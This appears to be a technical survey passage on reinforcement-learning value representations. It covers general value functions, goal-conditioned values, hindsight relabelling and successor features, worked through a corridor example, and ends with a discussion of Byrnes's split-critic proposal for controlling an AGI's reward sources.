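Degris and Modayil (2012), in *Scaling-Up Knowledge for a Cognizant Robot*, trained 20 prediction demons on the same robot. Each predicted what a sensor or motor reading would be if the robot kept repeating one action, over periods from 10 milliseconds to a second. Errors fell substantially in the first half hour. Without individual tuning, every demon eventually did better than the best constant guess, which is a weak baseline.

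### Predictions beside the critic

The answers at S in the table are 2 steps, 3.24 units of food and a probability of 0, and adding them would be meaningless. Unlike component values, GVFs don't have to add up to the value of the task, so a designer can leave an agent's critic as it is and add demons beside it. Even if the agent's reward is the minimum of food and gold, so that its value can't be split into a food part and a gold part, two demons can still predict how much food and how much gold its policy will collect.

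The drawback is that these predictions are not connected to the value. If the designer removed the food and the gold, V(S) would fall to zero, but the door would still be two steps away and the agent would still need the key to open it. The two demons describe how the corridor works, whether or not the agent has any reason to walk through it. A demon that predicted the flickering of a lamp could be just as accurate, even if the lamp had no effect on reward.

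An agent may also choose actions without using its demons' answers. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that they made only suggestive comments about how an agent could use its knowledge. They let individual control demons drive the robot, but no experiment used a set of predictions to improve performance on a separate task.

### Demons that refer to other demons

Demons can also use each other's policies and answers. A prediction demon can take its policy from a control demon, for example to predict what the light sensor will read if the robot follows a wall for as long as it can. A demon can also use another demon's answer as its terminal cumulant. In Sutton and colleagues' example, one demon measures whether the robot is near an obstacle by learning the probability of a bump within a few seconds of random movement. A second demon uses that answer to predict whether the robot will be near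 an obstacle when it reaches the end of a wall.

In the corridor, this mechanism can link the key to the door. Call the demon for the table's third question the door demon. Its answer is 0 at S, where the agent has no key, and 1 at K, where it has one. Now add a key demon with these question functions:

- Its policy is to step to K.
- Its prediction stops on arrival at K.
- Its cumulant is 0.
- Its terminal cumulant is the door demon's answer.

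The key demon's answer at S is therefore 0 + 1 = 1. The agent will fail to open the door if it goes there directly from S, and will succeed if it goes to K first. The difference between the two answers, 1 − 0, measures what fetching the key contributes. If someone unlocked the door, the door demon would learn an answer of 1 at S, and the difference would fall to zero.

The key demon still stores only a number, as does the critic at K, which uses the 13 stored at D. But the key demon's terminal cumulant refers to the door demon, so a reader can follow the link from the key to the door. In *Temporal-Difference Networks*, Sutton and Tanner (2015) distinguish two ways to define such a prediction. The extensive definition relates it to measurable data, in this case whether the door opens after a visit to K. The TD definition relates it to other predictions, in this case the door demon's prediction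 at K. Both definitions give the same number if the door demon is accurate, but only the TD definition contains the link. An error in the door demon's prediction at K will also make the key demon's prediction at S wrong.

Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, describes three ways to build on a prediction. It can be an input to another prediction, another prediction's cumulant or terminal cumulant, or the quantity that a new policy learns to maximize. Ring illustrates the second way with a prediction of the number of steps to the nearest wall. Another prediction, "Steps to wall on my left", uses the first one's answer after a left turn as its terminal cumulant. To illustrate the third, Ring imagines a basketball player who can predict the chance of scoring from any position. The player learns to move to where this chance is highest, and then to predict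 how many steps away the nearest good position is.

In a thought experiment, Ring stacks twelve layers of such predictions, starting with a robot's camera pixels and a touch sensor and ending with something like rooms and floor plans. Ring chose every question by hand and assumed a perfect learning algorithm, so the experiment illustrates what GVFs could express but doesn't show what a robot can learn.

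Links between predictions don't settle what is a means and what is an end, as the basketball example shows. A good position matters only because of the shot, but the only objective of the policy for getting there is to maximize the predicted chance of scoring. Similarly, a control demon that maximized the door demon's answer would fetch the key even if there were nothing behind the door. To learn that the key is only a means, a reader would have to follow the links from this demon's objective to the task reward, if someone had added them.

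Links that form a cycle can also make the values grow without limit. *General Value Function Networks* (Schlegel, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which two GVFs use each other's answers as cumulants, with a discount factor of 0.95. If all their values start at 1, every round of updates multiplies them by 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. The paper proves that exact updates converge if the links contain no cycles, each linked cumulant is a weighted sum of other answers, and a standard condition on stopping holds.

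### Where the questions come from

In all these examples, people chose the questions. Schlegel and colleagues' network uses GVF answers as its memory of the past. They also relied on experts and simple rules to choose the questions, and found that the choice affected both learning and final accuracy.

Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, trained a second network to choose the questions. This question network outputs cumulants and discount factors, while the main network learns the task and the answers. Every question is about the agent's current policy. Training repeats three steps:

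1. The main network makes several updates, learning from both the task and the current questions.
2. The algorithm adds up the task loss (the quantity that training on the task tries to reduce) over those updates.
3. It calculates how a small change to the question network would have changed this loss, and makes a change that would have lowered it.

Veeriah and colleagues first trained the main network's shared layers only on answering questions. With discovered questions, the agent reached optimal policies in two small navigation tasks. In three Atari games, it learned more slowly than IMPALA, a standard agent that trains those layers directly on the task, but reached about the same scores. Random questions and questions written by hand led to almost no learning in the Atari games.

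Two questions were too few in one of the navigation tasks, while 128 slowed learning. The agent learned nothing useful when step 1 had only one or two updates, probably because a question takes time to affect what the network learns.

The benefits were less consistent when the shared layers also learned from the task. On the ten Atari games where an older kind of extra prediction had helped most, the discovered questions led to large gains in six, small gains in two and losses in two.

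A question can help training without meaning anything to a person. The question network computes unnamed cumulants from future observations, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one measures, as with reward sources learned from a total. The agent also doesn't need the answers to choose its actions, so even a well-understood question may not directly affect its decisions.

Later designs reduce both problems. The agent in *Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making* (2021) learns the policies as well as the cumulants, and uses the answers as inputs when choosing actions. Nath, Subbaraj and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels*, also use the answers as inputs, and derive each cumulant from one object that the network finds in the image. A reader can then see which object a question concerns, but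 still has to infer which property matters. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) applies Veeriah and colleagues' two-network design to a share-trading agent.

### Predicting when and how a machine will fail

When people know what they want to predict, they can write the questions themselves. Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026), in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, do this for machines that wear out. The machine chooses no actions, so the policy is its normal operation. To predict its remaining life, they use a cumulant of 1 for each operating cycle and stop counting at failure, as in the question about steps until the door opens. For each type of failure, a separate GVF has a cumulant of 1 on the step where that failure happens and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, its value is the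 probability that the machine will eventually fail in that way.

Yan and colleagues also describe a version that splits the remaining life by type of failure. Suppose a machine has a 40 per cent chance of failing in one way after 50 cycles and a 60 per cent chance of failing in another way after 100. The first type of failure contributes 0.4 × 50 = 20 cycles to its expected remaining life and the second contributes 0.6 × 100 = 60, for a total of 80. These GVFs have a meaningful sum because they divide one quantity between mutually exclusive outcomes.

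Discounting would change what the failure GVFs mean. With a discount factor of 0.995, the scores for the two failure types, rescaled to add up to 1, would be about 0.46 and 0.54 instead of 0.4 and 0.6. The earlier failure gets more weight, so a user who read the scores as probabilities would overestimate how likely it is.

GVFs are attractive in practice because they can learn from incomplete records by bootstrapping. A maintenance log that ends before the machine fails doesn't show how long the machine lasted, but it shows how one state led to the next. Yan and colleagues tested this on C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated records of jet engines running until they fail. They compared GVFs with the same kind of network trained directly on the final outcomes, first on complete records and then on 10 per cent of a pool of short, anonymous fragments. The table gives the average error in predicted remaining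 life as a share of the engine's lifetime.

| Data set | GVFs, complete records | Direct training, complete records | GVFs, fragments | Direct training, fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 0.224 | 0.283 | 0.228 | 0.410 |
| FD002 | 0.218 | 0.223 | 0.257 | 0.633 |
| FD003 | 0.212 | 0.287 | 0.248 | 0.653 |
| FD004 | 0.201 | 0.218 | 0.244 | 0.618 |

With complete records, the GVFs were somewhat more accurate than direct training. With fragments, the GVFs lost little accuracy, but direct training could use only the few fragments that included a failure, and its errors rose sharply. The figures may overstate accuracy, because Yan and colleagues chose each method's final settings by its error on the test engines.

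## Value functions that take a goal as input

The designs described so far need a separate output or a separate demon for every question. A designer who wanted to know how well an agent could reach each of a thousand places would need a thousand of them. A goal-conditioned value function takes the goal g as a second input, so one function covers every place:

V(s, g) = E[γ^T]

T is the number of steps the agent needs to get from s to g under the best policy for reaching g. If the agent never arrives, γ^T counts as 0. If nothing is random, the value is γ^d(s, g), where d(s, g) is the length of the shortest route.

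For the corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9, the values are:

| From | Goal K | Goal D | Goal F | Goal G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| K | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The zeros appear because the agent can't go back. The earlier corridor values don't discount the next step's reward, so under that convention a reward of 1 for entering g would be worth γ^(d−1). With the extra factor of γ here, multiplying the values for each part of a route gives the value for the whole route, which will be useful later.

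### One network for many goals

In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained single networks to estimate V(s, g) for many goals. A universal value function approximator, or UVFA, can in principle replace an unlimited number of Horde's demons. It can also estimate values for goals it never trained on, because nearby goals usually have similar values.

They compared two architectures. The simpler one joins the state and the goal into one input and feeds it to an ordinary network. The other uses two separate networks to turn the state and the goal into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings and written φ(s) and ψ(g). A simple function then combines the embeddings, usually the dot product, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the results.

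The two-network version allows a faster way to train when some values are already known:

1. Put the known values in a table with one row per state and one column per goal.
2. Find a short list of numbers for each row and each column whose dot products come close to the known values.
3. Train one network to produce each row's list from its state, and the other to produce each column's list from its goal.

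Part of the corridor's table shows why this works. If the states S, K and D are assigned the numbers 1, 1.11 and 1.23, and the goals F and G are assigned 0.729 and 0.656, multiplying each state's number by each goal's number reproduces all six values, apart from rounding. If nobody had observed the value of G from D, it could be estimated from the other entries. D's value for F is 1.23 times S's, so its value for G should be 1.23 times S's value of 0.656, or about 0.81.

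Schaul and colleagues tested this in Lava World, a grid with deadly lava blocks and doors that teleport the agent to the next room. Training in stages was about ten times faster than training the whole network directly on the values. Short lists were enough for nearly optimal behaviour, though longer lists kept making the values more accurate. An agent can therefore choose the right actions while its values are still noticeably wrong, so good behaviour doesn't show that the values themselves can be read accurately.

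A UVFA can also learn from experience by bootstrapping, with a version of Q-learning that includes the goal:

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, g) + α [ r_g + γ_g maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′, g) ]

The reward r_g is 1 for reaching g and 0 otherwise, and γ_g is zero once the agent reaches g. Training was prone to instability because the network bootstrapped and generalized across goals at the same time. Schaul and colleagues stabilized it by replacing the dot product of the state and goal embeddings with γ raised to the distance between them, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. The agent didn't become optimal, but it generalized well if it trained on about a quarter of the possible state-goal pairs.

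### Goals outside the training set

How well a UVFA handles a new goal depends on how close that goal is to the training goals. In a one-room Lava World, Schaul and colleagues trained a network on a random half of the possible goals, and it was still useful for the other half. A harder test used a grid of four rooms, with training goals in only three of them. The agent had seen the fourth room's states during training, but never as goals. It scored 24 ± 8 per cent on goals in that room, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 100.

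They also trained a UVFA on the answers of 12 demons. Its mean squared error was 0.6 on the demons' own goals and 0.4 on 25 new ones. The values probably aren't on a scale from 0 to 1, since errors that large would make the estimates almost useless. In Ms. Pac-Man, where each goal was to eat a particular pellet, they trained on 29 pellets and compared the estimated values for five others with those learned by separate demons. The maps of values look alike, but the paper gives no score for their similarity.

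Even poor initial value estimates for a new goal can reduce the training needed to learn it. In a three-room Lava World, a network already trained on other goals performed well on new ones after about 1,000 further samples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 100,000.

### Learning from failed attempts

An agent that gets a reward only on reaching its goal learns very little if it never gets there. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to learn from the failures. If a robot tries to push a box to one spot and the box ends up somewhere else, the algorithm stores the attempt as it happened. It then stores a second copy with the box's final position as the goal, so that the attempt counts as a success. The method needs off-policy learning, since the robot was pursuing a different goal when it made those moves.

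Their simplest test was a row of bits that the agent had to turn into a target pattern by flipping one bit at a time. A standard DQN agent solved rows of up to 13 bits. With relabelled goals, it solved rows of up to 50, although a row of 50 bits has more than a thousand trillion possible patterns. They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a point in the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. The best extra goals were a few positions that the object reached later in the same attempt.

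Lifting needed extra help, so half of the training attempts started with the box already in the gripper. The method also needs a rule for identifying which goal a state satisfies. This rule is easy to write when the goal is an object's position.

### Reachable goals and wanted goals

Like the demon that counts the steps to the door, goal-conditioned values don't record which places are worth reaching. K has a value of 0.729 for goal G whether G contains gold, a trap or nothing. The agent pursues whichever goal it receives as input, and the value function doesn't include the reason for choosing that goal.

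Someone who knows the rewards can sometimes rebuild the ordinary value. From S, removing the extra factor of 0.9 gives 4 × 0.81 for the food and 10 × 0.729 for the gold, for a total of 10.53. This works because the best route to the gold also passes the food. At the earlier fork, where the agent can collect only one of the two rewards, adding the two values this way gives 14, which is the same mistake HRA makes.

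### Finding the states on the way

Goal-conditioned values do offer something that component values can't, which is a test for whether one state is on the way to another. Going from s to g through a state k is one of the available routes, so the shortest route can't be longer:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, k) + d(k, g)

Since a longer distance means a smaller value, this becomes

V(s, g) ≥ V(s, k) V(k, g)

The two sides are equal exactly when k lies on a shortest route. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of this inequality to Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 work on learning to reach goals.

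In the corridor, V(S, D) is 0.81 and V(S, K) V(K, D) is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so K is on the way to the door. Now add an alcove A beside S, one step away and one step back. V(S, A) is 0.9 and V(A, D) is 0.9³ = 0.729, which gives a product of only 0.656. Dividing this by 0.81 gives 0.81, or 0.9², so going through the alcove costs two extra steps. In general, the detour through k has the length

log_γ [ V(s, k) V(k, g) / V(s, g) ]

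Three goal-conditioned values can together show that K is on the way to the gold, which a value at S with no goal input can't. But this test doesn't show why a state is worth reaching. F passes it for goal G even though the food there is worth having for its own sake, and any stretch of empty floor between S and G would pass too. A state can also pass without the agent having to go through it, since states on a second route of the same length would pass as well.

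The test also assumes that the values are the best achievable. The values of an agent's actual policy may break the inequality, as *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) points out. If an agent wastes two steps whenever its goal is D, its V(S, D) is 0.656, which is less than 0.81, the product of the values through K.

Another assumption is that the task ends when the agent reaches the goal. *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that almost all common benchmarks let the agent continue after that. The agent can then earn more reward by staying at a goal, which inflates V(s, k). *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) proves a version of the inequality that corrects for this by dividing the product by V(k, k).

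### How errors affect the test

Learned values are never exact, so a strict test for equality would reject nearly everything. Suppose a critic estimates V(S, K) and V(K, D) at 0.88 each and V(S, D) at 0.83, with each estimate wrong by 0.02. The product of the first two is 0.774, which is less than 0.83, so K appears to be two-thirds of a step off the route.

A small error in the value corresponds to more steps when the goal is farther away. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal 100 steps away has a value of 0.366, and an error of 0.01 is equivalent to almost three steps. At 500 steps the value is 0.0066, and an error of 0.001 is equivalent to about 15 steps. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, measured such errors on a line of states where the true distances are known. On a line of 2,048 states, a standard temporal-difference method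 misjudged the longer distances by 9.1 steps on average. Their method learns short stretches before the longer ones that depend on them. Its error barely grew with the length of the line, and was 1.8 steps on a line of 1,024 states.

Searching for an intermediate state k makes the problem worse, because the state with the highest product may be the one that the critic overestimates most. Park and colleagues encountered this when they turned the inequality into a training rule that moves V(s, g) towards the highest product found. They got good results only after limiting k to states between s and g on the same recorded trajectory and softening the maximum. A simulated humanoid then reached its goal in a giant maze 79 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for one-step temporal-difference learning.

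Training on products can also make the test misleading. Jeon and Lee train V(s, g) to equal the product through the midpoint of a recorded route, even if the route is indirect. If a critic were trained only this way, every state on a recorded detour would pass the test. They add a second training objective to find shorter routes by combining recordings.

### Chance and incomplete goals

In a random environment, a state can be on the way to the goal even though the product of values through it is far below V(s, g). *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes a teleporter that sends the agent from s to A or B with equal probability. The goal is one step from A and ten steps from B. With a discount factor of 0.99, V(s, g) is 0.938. V(s, A) is only 0.495, because the agent lands at A only half the time, so the product V(s, A)V(A, g) is 0.490. The detour formula would therefore put A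 about 65 steps out of the way, although half of all journeys go through A by the shortest possible route.

The inequality still holds here, but training on recorded steps as if the agent could choose them gives the wrong values. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the product rule then learns the value of the luckiest route, which in this example is 0.980. Hindsight relabelling has a similar bias because it picks the goal after the teleporter has sent the agent somewhere. Their remedy adds a one-step temporal-difference target, which averages over the possible outcomes, and reweights the relabelled goals. In four mazes with teleporters, their method had an average success rate of 42.2 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for Park and colleagues' method.

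A goal that describes only part of a state causes a different failure. In *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) trained a one-legged robot to hop to a given position. One method they tested teaches the robot to act as if its goal were halfway to the real one. The robot learned to leap at the halfway point and then lost its balance. The value of reaching the halfway point multiplied by the value of going on from there would still have been high, because the first counts arriving in any posture and the second assumes the robot is standing upright.

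### Skills and waypoints

Some agents split the work between a high-level policy, which chooses a skill or a waypoint, and a low-level policy, which carries it out. *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) extends UVFAs to agents with several skills. A high-level value Q(s, g, o) estimates how useful skill o is for reaching g from s, and a low-level value also takes the action as input. State, goal, skill and action each get their own embedding, so the table of values to factor has three or four dimensions instead of two.

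Arora trained the networks on 25 goals in three of the four rooms, and they also guided the agent well to goals in the fourth. An ordinary UVFA did much worse, apparently because it had to represent the state, skill and action in a single embedding. Bootstrapping was highly unstable, as it was for Schaul and colleagues. The high-level values show which skill is useful for which goal, but the skills are unlabeled, so Arora had to look at where each one worked to find that it specialized in certain rooms.

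Agents that choose waypoints leave a clearer record of why they are heading for a state. If the high-level policy receives G as its goal and outputs K, the agent is heading for K because of G. This structure doesn't always make an agent more capable. On five very long tasks, Jeon and Lee's method, which has no hierarchy, averaged 64 per cent success against 55 per cent for the best hierarchical method, though the hierarchical method did better on both tasks that involved moving blocks.

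### A critic for a sequence of goals

Serris and colleagues put the waypoints into the critic instead. During training, a planner supplies a sequence of goals g₁, g₂, …, gₙ that ends with the final goal. The actor sees only the final goal, so it can work without the planner later. The critic takes two goals as input, the one that the actor is pursuing and the one whose reward it should count:

V(s, g₁ … gₙ) = Σᵢ V(s, gᵢ, gₙ)

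Each term is the expected discounted reward for reaching gᵢ while the actor pursues gₙ, where the agent receives a reward of 1 only the first time it reaches gᵢ. The proof is the same as for reward sources, with an extra step to show that each goal gives no further reward once the agent has reached it. All the terms are values under the same policy, so the sum is exact.

For the plan K, D, G in the corridor, the terms at S are 1, 0.9 and 0.729, which total 2.629. These rewards follow the earlier convention, without the extra factor of γ. The critic therefore has separate values for fetching the key and reaching the gold, and its second goal input shows which of them the actor is pursuing.

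This design comes closer than the earlier ones to labelling means and ends, but the labels come from the planner. Serris and colleagues drew the planner's maps by hand for three environments and spaced the waypoints evenly in the other two. The rewards also make the distinction less clear, because the agent gets 1 for the key, the same as for the gold. Suppose a passage that isn't on the planner's map leads from S to G in two steps. Taking the passage has a value of 0.9, since the agent collects only the reward for G. The planned route has a value of 2.629, so the actor learns to fetch a key it doesn't need.

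In five simulated tasks, this method had the best average success rate and avoided the hopping robot's failure, but it needed more computation. Each recorded step involved 2.4 to 5.1 goals on average, so a batch of 256 steps required 624 to 1,315 training targets.

### Goals chosen in advance

Schaul and colleagues set aside where goals come from. In all these systems, people decided what could count as a goal, and that decision limits what the values can estimate. The Ms. Pac-Man network takes the coordinates of a pellet, so it can estimate how easily the player could eat that pellet but not how easily she could avoid a ghost. The robot arm's goals are positions of an object, so its values can't estimate how easily the arm could move the object gently.

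The network returns a number for every pair of a state and a chosen goal, including pairs it was never trained on. Chowdhury and colleagues show that Park and colleagues' rule trains a pair only if some recorded trajectory leads from the state to the goal. The estimates for other pairs depend on the network's initialization and how it generalizes, and nothing in the output distinguishes them from values learned from experience.

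## Successor features and changing a reward after training

The successor representation predicts which states an agent will visit under its current policy, whereas goal-conditioned values show how quickly the agent could reach each state if it tried. Dayan (1993) introduced the representation in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, arguing that an agent should treat two states as similar if similar states tend to follow them.

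For a fixed policy, M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of future visits to s′ from s:

M(s, s′) = E[ I(s₁ = s′) + γI(s₂ = s′) + γ²I(s₃ = s′) + … ]

Here s₁ is the next state, s₂ is the one after that, and I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. (Many papers also count the current state as a visit. Starting with the next one fits the corridor's rewards, which arrive on entering a state.) Multiplying the visits by the rewards gives the ordinary value:

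V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward for entering s′ and the sum covers all states. The corridor has these visits and values:

| From | K | D | F | G | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 3.24 + 7.29 = 10.53 |
| K | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 3.6 + 8.1 = 11.7 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

An agent can learn the table by temporal-difference learning, with visits in place of rewards. To update K's row, it counts 1 for the visit to D and adds 0.9 times D's row. The update needs no reward, so the agent can learn the table before anyone puts food or gold in the corridor.

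Unlike a split by source, the successor representation shows where the agent collects its reward. In the earlier pair of gold-only corridors, a critic split by source stores a gold value of 11.7 at K in both corridors. With the successor representation, K's value is 0.9 × 13 if the gold is at F and 0.81 × 14.44 if it is at G, so a reader can tell the corridors apart. If the designer also labels the reward in each state as food or gold, the record covers both source and place. Like any prediction for a single policy, this record doesn't show whether the agent needs the key.

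It is also harder to tell from an entry when a visit will happen than the corridor example suggests. An entry of 0.81 could mean that a visit is certain in three steps or that there is an 81 per cent chance of one on the next step.

### From states to features

The successor representation needs a number for every pair of states, which soon becomes impractical. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced states with features, which are numbers that describe a step. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, r = φ · w, where φ is the list of features and w the list of weights. The successor features of an action are

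ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]

and its value is Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w. As the review *Predictive representations* (2024) notes, successor features are the same as the successor representation if there is one feature per state, equal to 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. If the features are the reward sources themselves, the successor features are the component values of a split critic. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) uses this second choice, replacing the features with actual rewards.

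The choice of features determines what the record contains and how large it is. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) compared two extremes of this choice in a room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, only one of which was valuable at any time. The successor representation stored 1,296 numbers and the value function split by reward source stored 108, but the two agents performed about equally well as the valuable object changed.

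A feature doesn't have to carry any reward yet. Suppose the corridor agent also has a feature for opening the door, with a weight of 0. The successor feature for opening the door is 1 at K. If the designer later adds a reward of 2 for opening the door, K's value rises at once to 13.7. A critic with heads for only food and gold would have to learn the new reward from experience.

### Switching off a reward source

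*Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (Byrnes, 2021) proposes split critics as a safety measure for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The agent adds up the component values to compare options and trains its actor on the total, so at first it behaves exactly as it would with a single value.

Byrnes expects that when the agent gives a thought or action a high value, people could see which reward source that value comes from, however indirect the route. If they decided that a source was a mistake, they could also leave it out of the sum, and the agent would immediately calculate values "as if that component of the reward signal had never existed".

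To see what this saves, suppose that the designer stops paying for gold. A critic with one output has to learn of the change from experience. With a learning rate of 1, its values change like this:

| Episodes without gold | V(S) | V(K) | V(D) | V(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.53 | 11.7 | 13 | 10 |
| 1 | 10.53 | 11.7 | 13 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.53 | 11.7 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.53 | 3.6 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 3.6 | 4 | 0 |

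The value of S stays the same for three episodes after the change. With a split critic, the designer sets the weight on gold to 0, and all four values match the last row before the agent takes another step.

This works because the designer knows about the change and edits the weight. If somebody emptied the chest without telling the agent, the gold head would need the same four episodes. An agent with a successor representation would need only one visit to G, because it stores the reward at G once and uses it to calculate every state's value.

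Animals can make this kind of adjustment. In an experiment that Millidge and colleagues modelled, rats learned that one lever brought sugar and another brought extremely unpleasant salt water. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, which they had never experienced, and the rats immediately approached the salt lever. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can't explain this, since the rats had never found the salt rewarding. A separate value for salt can explain it if the body changes the weight on that value, but Millidge and colleagues have to assume that the value is built in.

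### A pantry behind the door

Byrnes's "as if" is too strong. Suppose an agent at D can also step into a pantry, which gives 7 in food and ends the episode. While gold is rewarded, going forward from D is worth 13, so the agent ignores the pantry. Without gold, going forward is worth only 4, so the best policy from K is to open the door and enter the pantry, which is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The agent would have learned this value for K if gold had never existed. But the split critic's value for K is 3.6, because its food component still describes the old policy, under which the agent walks past the pantry.

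The agent might still act correctly at D, where it can compare 7 for the pantry with 4 for going forward. But the error causes a wrong choice earlier, at K, if there is also a snack there that gives 5 in food and ends the episode. The agent compares 5 with 3.6 and takes the snack, giving up a plan worth 6.3.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, call this problem policy revaluation. They simulated agents in mazes and tested whether each could adapt to a change without new journeys through the maze. They exposed the agents to each change only locally, for example by placing them next to a new barrier.

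| How the agent gets its values | New reward | Blocked path | Reward that calls for a new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary temporal-difference learning | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Stored successor representation | Adapts | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation recalculated before each decision | Adapts | Adapts | Fails |
| Successor representation updated by replaying past steps | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts |
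| Full planning | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts |

The second agent fails when a path is blocked because its rows store long-run visits. If someone bricked up the door in the corridor, an agent dropped at K would correct K's row, but S's row would still predict visits to F and G. The third agent avoids this by learning which state follows which and rebuilding the whole table. But it rebuilds the table for its old policy, so it would still undervalue K in the pantry example.

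The fourth agent replays remembered steps between decisions. In each update, it assumes the best next action under the current rewards instead of the action it took at the time. After Russek and colleagues let it replay 10,000 steps, it found the route to the larger reward. With too little replay, it could handle only the first kind of change. People seem to have similar trouble. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites experiments in which participants had difficulty adjusting when paths or the best policy changed.

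### Generalized policy improvement

Barreto and colleagues offer a quicker repair, which they call generalized policy improvement. The agent keeps the successor features of several policies, usually ones it learned for earlier tasks. When the weights change, it evaluates every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value it finds:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

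where ψᵢ holds the successor features of stored policy i. Suppose the agent once learned a policy for a task in which only food paid. Its choice at K after the removal of gold looks like this, with food and gold in brackets:

| Action at K | Features under the old policy | Features under the food policy | Highest value without gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on to D | (3.6, 8.1) | (6.3, 0) | 6.3 |
| Take the snack | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 5 |

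The agent goes on to D and then to the pantry, with no further learning.

Generalized policy improvement avoids HRA's mistake of adding up separate maxima because it adds up the sources for each policy before taking a maximum over policies. With exact features, the values it compares are therefore all returns the agent could get. At the earlier fork between food and gold, where HRA's method would wait forever, an agent with one stored policy for each side goes right because it values waiting at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right at 10.

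Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored values are exact, the new policy does at least as well from every state as the best of the stored policies. It can do better than all of them, because it may follow one policy in one state and another in the next. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the new policy can do worse than the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows a loss of 2, which is more than the difference between the pantry and the snack.

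The guarantee is only relative to the policies in the library. If the agent had stored only its old policy, it would take the snack. Taking the snack is worth 5, which satisfies the theorem because it beats the old policy's 3.6, but it is 1.3 less than the best policy is worth.

A second theorem does limit the distance from the best policy. With exact values, the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × φ_max × (distance from the new weights to the nearest stored weights)

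where φ_max is the largest size of the feature list on any step. This supports the intuition that an agent should do well on a task similar to one it has solved. As a number, though, it can be very loose. If we measure the features in units of reward, φ_max in the corridor is 10, and switching gold off moves the weights from (1, 1) to (1, 0), a distance of 1. The old policy alone then gives a bound of 200, although no episode without gold can pay more than 7.

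The method does much better in practice than this bound suggests. Barreto and colleagues built a navigation task with three classes of objects, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks. Their agent's average return was more than double that of a method that reuses old policies without successor features, and that method's return was about double that of ordinary Q-learning. They also trained a simulated robot arm to reach four targets and tested it on eight others. Training on one target improved its performance on all the rest, including the eight test targets.

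### Planning, habits and cost

Byrnes had found no earlier work that tested this idea, and readers of the post pointed to successor features as a close match. In another reply, a reader questioned whether the problem arises for every agent. The reader argued that a model-based agent, which predicts the results of its actions step by step, would find that plans for getting gold no longer bring reward and would change them at once. Byrnes didn't fully agree, because "model-based" covers many designs.

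The objection is right about an agent that plans all the way to the end of the episode. But an agent may look only a few steps ahead and use a stored value for everything after that. Suppose that the corridor agent looks three steps ahead from S after gold stops paying:

| Plan from S | Single stored value at F | Split value at F, gold off |
|---|---|---|
| Forward to F, then continue | 3.24 + 7.29 = 10.53 | 3.24 + 0 = 3.24 |
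| Into the pantry | 5.67 | 5.67 |

With a single stored value, the agent still sets out for the gold, but with a split critic it chooses the pantry. Planning finds the new policy here, and the split removes the gold's contribution from the value used where planning stops.

Byrnes also warns that the proposal edits the values but not the actor. If someone suddenly stopped caring whether the people they look up to admire them, jokes would still occur to them. They might tell one out of habit, but the idea would lose its appeal as soon as they considered it. Byrnes thinks this is probably enough for safety, because dangerous behaviour would come from clever new plans, which the agent would check against its values.

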